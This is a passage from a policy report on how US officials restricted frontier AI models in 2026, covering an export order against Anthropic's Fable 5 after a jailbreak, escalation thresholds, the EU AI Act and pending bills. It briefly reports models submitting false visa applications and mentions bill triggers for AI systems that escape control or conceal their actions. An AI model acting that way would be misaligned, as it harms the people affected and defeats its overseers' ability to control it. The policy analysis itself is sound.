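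Companies have to pay for the audits and open sensitive records to more people. Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' plan to meet regularly to set safety standards could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The accord also covers only its signatories. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting but did not sign.

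### How voluntary are these measures?

The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump described the industry accord as "morally binding" and as a form of self-policing, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

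There is a good case for this approach. Officials can change an informal arrangement within days, while a detailed regulation might be out of date before it takes effect. Congress has also given agencies few powers between a request and an export order, so an administration that wants to avoid an export order has to ask companies to cooperate. Companies get benefits in return, such as closer work with government security experts, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June 2 order. The GPT-5.6 preview also disrupted users less than the export order did. OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for a new model, while Anthropic's customers lost access for 19 days to one they were already using.

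Critics with very different politics call the result a licensing system. The Center for American Progress considers the framework "voluntary" in name only, because the export order is an implicit threat to every future frontier model. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than President Biden's approach. HSF Kramer advises that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for developers not to take part. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model and that the June order may have been legitimate, but it objects mainly to secret decisions that no court or legislature reviews.

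A government can properly back a request with a threat, and Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid depends on this, but the company has to know what counts as cooperating. Officials have not published the framework and have kept the threshold classified, and the published order sets no conditions for a developer to go ahead with a release. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. If Anthropic's account of the early tests is right, the company had cooperated before the launch and still received an export order.

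OpenAI probably felt the most pressure. It limited the release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after Commerce had restricted its main rival, and its chief executive made clear that he would have preferred an open launch. The export order may not have changed OpenAI's decision, since the company may have shared some of the government's concerns or wanted its goodwill. Early testing was more clearly voluntary at first, because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to it almost two years before the export order. Refusing would be much riskier for a developer now. The accord looks the most voluntary, since Microsoft's chief executive could attend the signing without joining. It also requires the least of companies, which can choose their own auditors and face no stated penalty.

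The pressure works only on developers that need good relations with Washington. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the framework, who said that companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that." A Chinese developer can release an open-weight model without an American review, a list of approved users or an auditor.

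## When to move to a harsher measure, and who decides

If a developer refuses to answer officials' questions, or its repair fails, officials have to decide whether to limit the model to approved users, suspend it or take it off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made that decision without an interagency review or any published test results. EU law provides a more gradual procedure, and members of Congress and outside experts have proposed others for the United States.

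### Grounds for escalation

The right next step depends on what has gone wrong.

| Problem | What officials should establish first | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses to answer | It received specific written questions and had enough time to reply | A binding demand, such as a subpoena |
| The model has a dangerous capability that no other available model or tool offers | Users can reach the capability through the public version, with its safeguards on | Access for approved users only, or suspension if a fix is far off |
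| A fix fails | Independent testers get past it, for example with small changes to the reported technique | A second deadline, with tighter access until the developer meets it |
| Harm is under way | Logs or victims' records link real attacks to the model | Blocking the accounts involved, then suspending the model if the attacks continue |

A developer's refusal to answer an information request is the weakest reason to restrict its model, because it shows only that officials lack information. If the developer also defies a subpoena and the possible harm is severe, officials can reasonably assume the worst about the missing answers, since otherwise a company could protect itself by withholding information.

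If a patch works less well than first thought, a shutdown becomes worthwhile at a much lower level of expected harm. In the earlier invented example, where a patch costs 3 a day and a shutdown 30, the patch was the better choice until the expected harm reached 135 a day. If new tests show that the patch prevents only 20% of the harm instead of 80%, that threshold falls to about 34 a day.

Even confirmed attacks do not always justify a long shutdown. In the low-risk example, the expected harm rises from 20 to 100 a day once officials know that attackers are using the flaw. If a patch is ready, applying it still leads to less total harm than a shutdown, 23 a day against 30. If the patch is not ready, officials should suspend the model until it is, because the expected harm is 100 for each day the unpatched model stays online.

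### Starting with a harsh measure

If the harm would be severe and fast, officials may not have time to try milder steps first. Suppose an unverified report means expected harm of 900 a day if true and none if false. Compared with doing nothing, a shutdown that does 30 a day of harm itself is worthwhile if the report has more than about a 3% chance of being true. The case for a shutdown is even stronger when a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

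But officials who acted on every report with a 3% chance of being true would be wrong about 97% of the time. Companies could also use such reports against their rivals. CEPA (2026), a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States, points out that Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. A harsh first measure should therefore last only as long as officials need to test the report. A few days of testing may raise the 3% chance to 60% or lower it to zero.

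### When a measure should end

A restriction should end when the developer's fix passes an independent test, when the original report turns out to be wrong, or when attackers can get the same help from a model that officials cannot restrict. Officials should state these conditions when they impose the restriction. In June, Anthropic had no written list of what it had to do to get Fable 5 back online.

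A restriction also needs an expiry date. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes one for the government's reviews of new models. If officials had not finished a review by then, the developer could release the model unless they invoked a specific legal power and explained why.

An expiry date helps because officials have a reason to keep restrictions too long. The public would blame them for an attack but would hardly notice the benefits users had lost. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cites a poll in which half of US adults said AI development should pause. But a short-staffed agency might miss its deadline and let a dangerous model return. Congress could reduce this risk by letting officials renew a restriction if they make a new finding, and by pausing the expiry period while a developer withholds records.

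### Articles 92 and 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU's procedure for general-purpose models applies when a request for information under Article 91 has not settled the matter, or when the AI Office needs to investigate a systemic risk. It has four main steps:

1. Dialogue about testing: before asking for access to a model, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.
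2. Evaluation: under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through the provider's ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give reasons and a deadline.
3. Dialogue about remedies: the provider can offer to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make that offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.
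4. Measures: under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Both dialogues are optional. The word "request" is misleading, because a provider that does not comply faces the same maximum fine as under Article 91. But a company that earns billions from one model might still prefer paying the fine to recalling the model.

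The Act also borrows procedural rights from EU product-safety law. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. If this procedure had applied on June 12, the ten days would have ended on June 26, when Commerce first eased its order. The Commission would have needed the urgency exception to act sooner.

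The Act sets no time limit for evaluations, no expiry date for restrictions and no special timetable for emergencies. A restriction would cover only the EU market, so attackers elsewhere could keep using the model.

The Commission gained these powers only in August 2026, and by early December there was no public sign that it had evaluated a model under Article 92 or requested a measure under Article 93, so it is too early to say whether the procedure works quickly enough.

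### Rasser's four levels of remedy

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, designed a similar procedure for the United States in response to the June order. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to turn CAISI into an independent agency and give it the power to impose four levels of remedy:

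| Level | Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| 2 | Moderate extra help to people who misuse the model | Conditions on its use, narrower access and more detailed logging |
| 3 | A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required mitigation |
| 4 | An acute national security threat | An emergency order, a classified review and involvement of other agencies |

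The agency would normally review each model for 30 days before release. If it later received a credible report of an acute threat, it could begin a 72-hour emergency review. At the end of that review, it would judge whether the report was valid and could impose a temporary remedy. Independent experts would then check the findings, and the agency would have to issue a full written decision within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline, its order would lapse. The government would have to justify the restriction throughout, and the developer could challenge it in court.

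Seventy-two hours is very short, since developers test their own models for months. Rasser replies that the agency would have to check only one specific claim, using results it already had from the pre-release review. This is realistic for a technique that another company has written up, as Amazon had, but less so for a vague intelligence warning.

The agency would also need many more people. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year.

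The levels are vague. The proposal does not define "moderate" extra help, and the same facts can fit more than one level. In June, the government could have called Amazon's discovery a narrow jailbreak, which is level 1. It could also have argued that Fable 5 had a high-risk capability and that someone had bypassed its safeguards, which is level 3.

### June 2026 under Rasser's scheme

The middle column of the table lists publicly reported events. The right-hand column shows what might have happened if Rasser's agency had already existed, had reviewed Fable 5 before its release and had received Amazon's report on the evening of June 11.

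| Date | What happened | What the agency might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11 | Amazon's chief executive told officials about the jailbreak | Asked Amazon for its full report and started the 72-hour review |
| Friday, June 12 | Officials called Anthropic, and Commerce issued the order at 5:21 p.m. | Sent Anthropic the report and requested its test results and logs, while Fable 5 stayed online |
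| Saturday, June 13 | Both models were offline, and the two sides gave conflicting accounts | Repeated the technique on Fable 5, tried harder tasks and tested other models |
| Sunday, June 14 | More than 80 security experts signed a letter against the order | Finished the review, chose a level and imposed a temporary remedy |
| June 15 to 25 | Talks stalled and then resumed | Had independent experts check its findings while Anthropic built a new classifier |
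| Friday, June 26 | Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 | Continued as before |
| Tuesday, June 30 | Commerce withdrew the order | Tested the new classifier and ended the remedy if the classifier passed |
| Tuesday, July 14 | Fable 5 had been back for almost two weeks | Reached its deadline for a written decision, counting from June 14 |

The outcome would have depended mostly on the tests with harder tasks. If the technique had failed on them, level 1 would have applied and Fable 5's users would have lost no days of access, though the new classifier would have blocked some of their harmless requests. If the technique had unlocked abilities that other models lacked, level 3 would have applied. Most users might have lost access from June 14 to June 30, or 16 days, which is only slightly better than 18, but approved security workers could have used the models from the start. If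 officials had put the chance of level 3 at one in four, the expected loss would have been four days.

Because of the review, Fable 5 would have stayed online about two days longer than it did. That delay would have been too long if a hostile group was already using the jailbreak, as the government reportedly suspected. With solid evidence of this, the agency could have gone straight to level 4, and the result might have looked much like the June order, apart from the independent check and the written decision.

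Rasser's remedies also differ from an export control in whom they affect. A patch or a list of approved users does not require the company to know every user's nationality, which Anthropic could not check in June. Even within export law, Commerce could have chosen a narrower rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted foreign nationals inside the United States from controls on emerging technologies because it worried about American business. With that exemption, Anthropic might have been able to block access from abroad and keep serving customers in the United States.

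### What the shutdown cost

Nobody has published an estimate of the total cost. Rasser writes of "millions of paying users", and at least one customer, Legion LegalTech, said its survival was at risk. However, Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have built much around it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Most customers therefore lost Fable 5's advantage over the next-best model and the time they spent switching. The lasting burden may be the one De Mooy describes for universities, health systems and banks, which now have to plan for a government cutting off an important supplier without warning.

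Security workers lost a tool for finding flaws. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that the earlier Mythos Preview helped the Firefox team fix 271 bugs in a single release. Its author, Krikorian, is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had early access to that model. By late May, Anthropic had, by its own count, reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, but only 97 had a patch. With about 94% of those flaws still unpatched, an 18-day gap in finding new ones probably did less damage than the total suggests. The loss was larger for teams that would have used the models to write and check the repairs.

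The effect on allies is harder to measure. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised borderless access, and that a Japanese developer promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." These companies must have built their models before June 12, so the order can only have affected the timing and advertising of the releases. The paper also cites the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the June order, so price and quality probably explain more of it than the order does.

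Still, allied governments have good reason to worry. CEPA concludes that Washington has shown it can withdraw access to AI unilaterally, immediately and worldwide. A government that relies on an American model for its hospitals or tax office has to take that into account, even if Commerce never repeats the order.

The shutdown's benefits are no clearer than its harms. Officials have not published evidence that it prevented an attack. Based on public evidence, level 1 of Rasser's scheme would probably have given similar protection with a small fraction of the harm, but classified evidence could change that judgment.

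### Reasons, replies and appeals

Under De Mooy's proposal, a developer would receive the decision with the evidence, the reasoning and the standard that officials applied. Officials could remove only specific national security details. The developer could then appeal to a different authority. Written reasons also help the government, because a company that knows exactly what is wrong can fix it sooner.

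Officials have argued that national security requires secrecy. Under export rules, the government has for decades published the encryption strength or computing performance at which a licence is required, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests the same compromise for AI models, with public annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

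American law gives companies some right to reply even in security cases. *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) concerned a presidential order that forced Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. Anthropic could have made a similar argument in June. The government might have answered that Ralls already owned its wind farms, while nobody has a property right to export. In an emergency, a company could reply after the order takes effect, as EU law allows.

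To treat developers equally, officials must test rival models for the same problem and disclose when a rival made the complaint. Rasser objects that in June the outcome depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number." Critics could reply that large developers would come to dominate the agency he proposes. To guard against this, he would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund it publicly instead of through industry fees, set conflict-of-interest rules and use several competing outside evaluators.

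Political motives are the hardest to rule out. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family has invested, and it wants Congress to be able to override a restriction. Rasser notes that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex" before the June order. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, and Rasser's argument does not depend on whether it was. But an official with such a dispute should not take part in a decision about the company, because outsiders could not tell whether the decision was based on the danger or the dispute.

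Publishing test results would also help outsiders judge an official's motives. De Mooy writes that, within days of the June 2 executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI published evaluations of two Chinese models in July, so the instruction either did not last or did not cover foreign models. If it covered only American models, the public would not see the evidence when the government restricted an American company.

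### Export controls as a threat

In October, Michael became responsible for the government's relations with AI developers, as a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported that he warned the administration could use export controls and other executive powers against developers that did not cooperate. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, adds that Michael cited past limits on encryption exports as a precedent and mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool. Michael said companies could count on the administration to "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue."

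Michael used June as his example, saying that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic disputes that it refused. If Michael's timing is right, officials had almost no time to test the model or send written questions between the refusal and the order, so any evidence of danger must have come earlier.

BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that, a month before, Michael had argued for the lighter approach of enforcing existing laws after problems occur rather than regulating products before their release. An export order also comes after a problem, but the company need not have broken any law.

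Michael's warning strengthens the charge that the administration licenses models by threat. The best reply is that cooperation needs a credible threat behind it, which is the premise of the enforcement pyramid. But a threat works well only if the company knows how to avoid it. A developer can respond to a threat tied to a published test by making its model safer, whereas a company threatened for being uncooperative may try to please officials, for example by accepting contract terms it considers wrong. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this a practical concern, especially because the warning comes from a Pentagon official.

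There is little evidence that the June threat led to more openness. Anthropic had just been subject to an export order, but according to the government it still took up to two weeks to report that its models had submitted false visa applications. A clear deadline might have worked better.

### Bills before Congress in December 2026

Several bills would replace this improvised system with written rules. Anthropic does not oppose written rules in principle. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that in June Dario Amodei endorsed mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe releases.

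| Bill | What it would authorise | Trigger | Length of an order | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model | An imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | In House committees, with one of its two main sponsors rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security could order anything from limits on use to a full shutdown | A "covered incident" | No limit stated | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
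| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers would have to report to Commerce within seven days; no shutdown power | A dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident | Not applicable | Introduced but not enacted |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed protections. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the bill as introduced in July. Commerce would normally have to warn the developer and let it fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. Each order would have to state its basis and what would end it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where Commerce would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Commerce could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Even without a renewal, the provisional and final orders could together last 135 days, more than seven times as long as the June order.

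The act would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another order like the one in June, because Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, which Commerce could argue is a different ground. To close the gap, Congress would have to say expressly whether export controls apply to the use of hosted models.

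The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, excludes information from its definition of catastrophic risk only if the public can already get it in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic therefore could not rely on this exception by showing that GPT-5.5 gives the same answer. It could still argue that GPT-5.5's answer is "publicly available", a phrase that appears elsewhere in the definition. The courts would have to decide how the two passages fit together.

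The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives officials more freedom and companies less protection. Any order must be proportionate, and possible steps include slowing the model, disabling one capability, suspending particular accounts and moving users to an older version. But a company has only 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the department does not reply within five days, the request counts as denied and the company must go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

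The AI Kill Switch Act's triggers cover models that escape control, conceal what they are doing or cause great damage by acting in ways nobody intended. They do not mention jailbreaks by users, though officials might try to include them under a clause on models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. Amazon's research would probably not have qualified, because the bill excludes structured testing. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the same exclusion might have applied even to the attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill.

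Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, who said officials were "far more likely" to misuse such a power than to stop an attack with it in time. He also fears that developers would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The risk of misuse is a good reason to add a time limit, which the bill lacks. The concern about competition applies to almost any safety rule, and customers may still demand more than the minimum.

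The third bill would give officials information but no new power to restrict models. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Commerce would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents. A seven-day limit would have required Anthropic to report the false visa applications sooner, if they counted as incidents under the bill.

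None of these bills was close to becoming law. Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast. Any bill that fails to pass by then has to start again. Lieu's chances may improve in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with her revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The main dispute is over state laws. The original bill would block states from adding requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports, while her revision would block only weaker ones.

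In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need, and well short of the two-thirds majorities that could override a veto by Trump.
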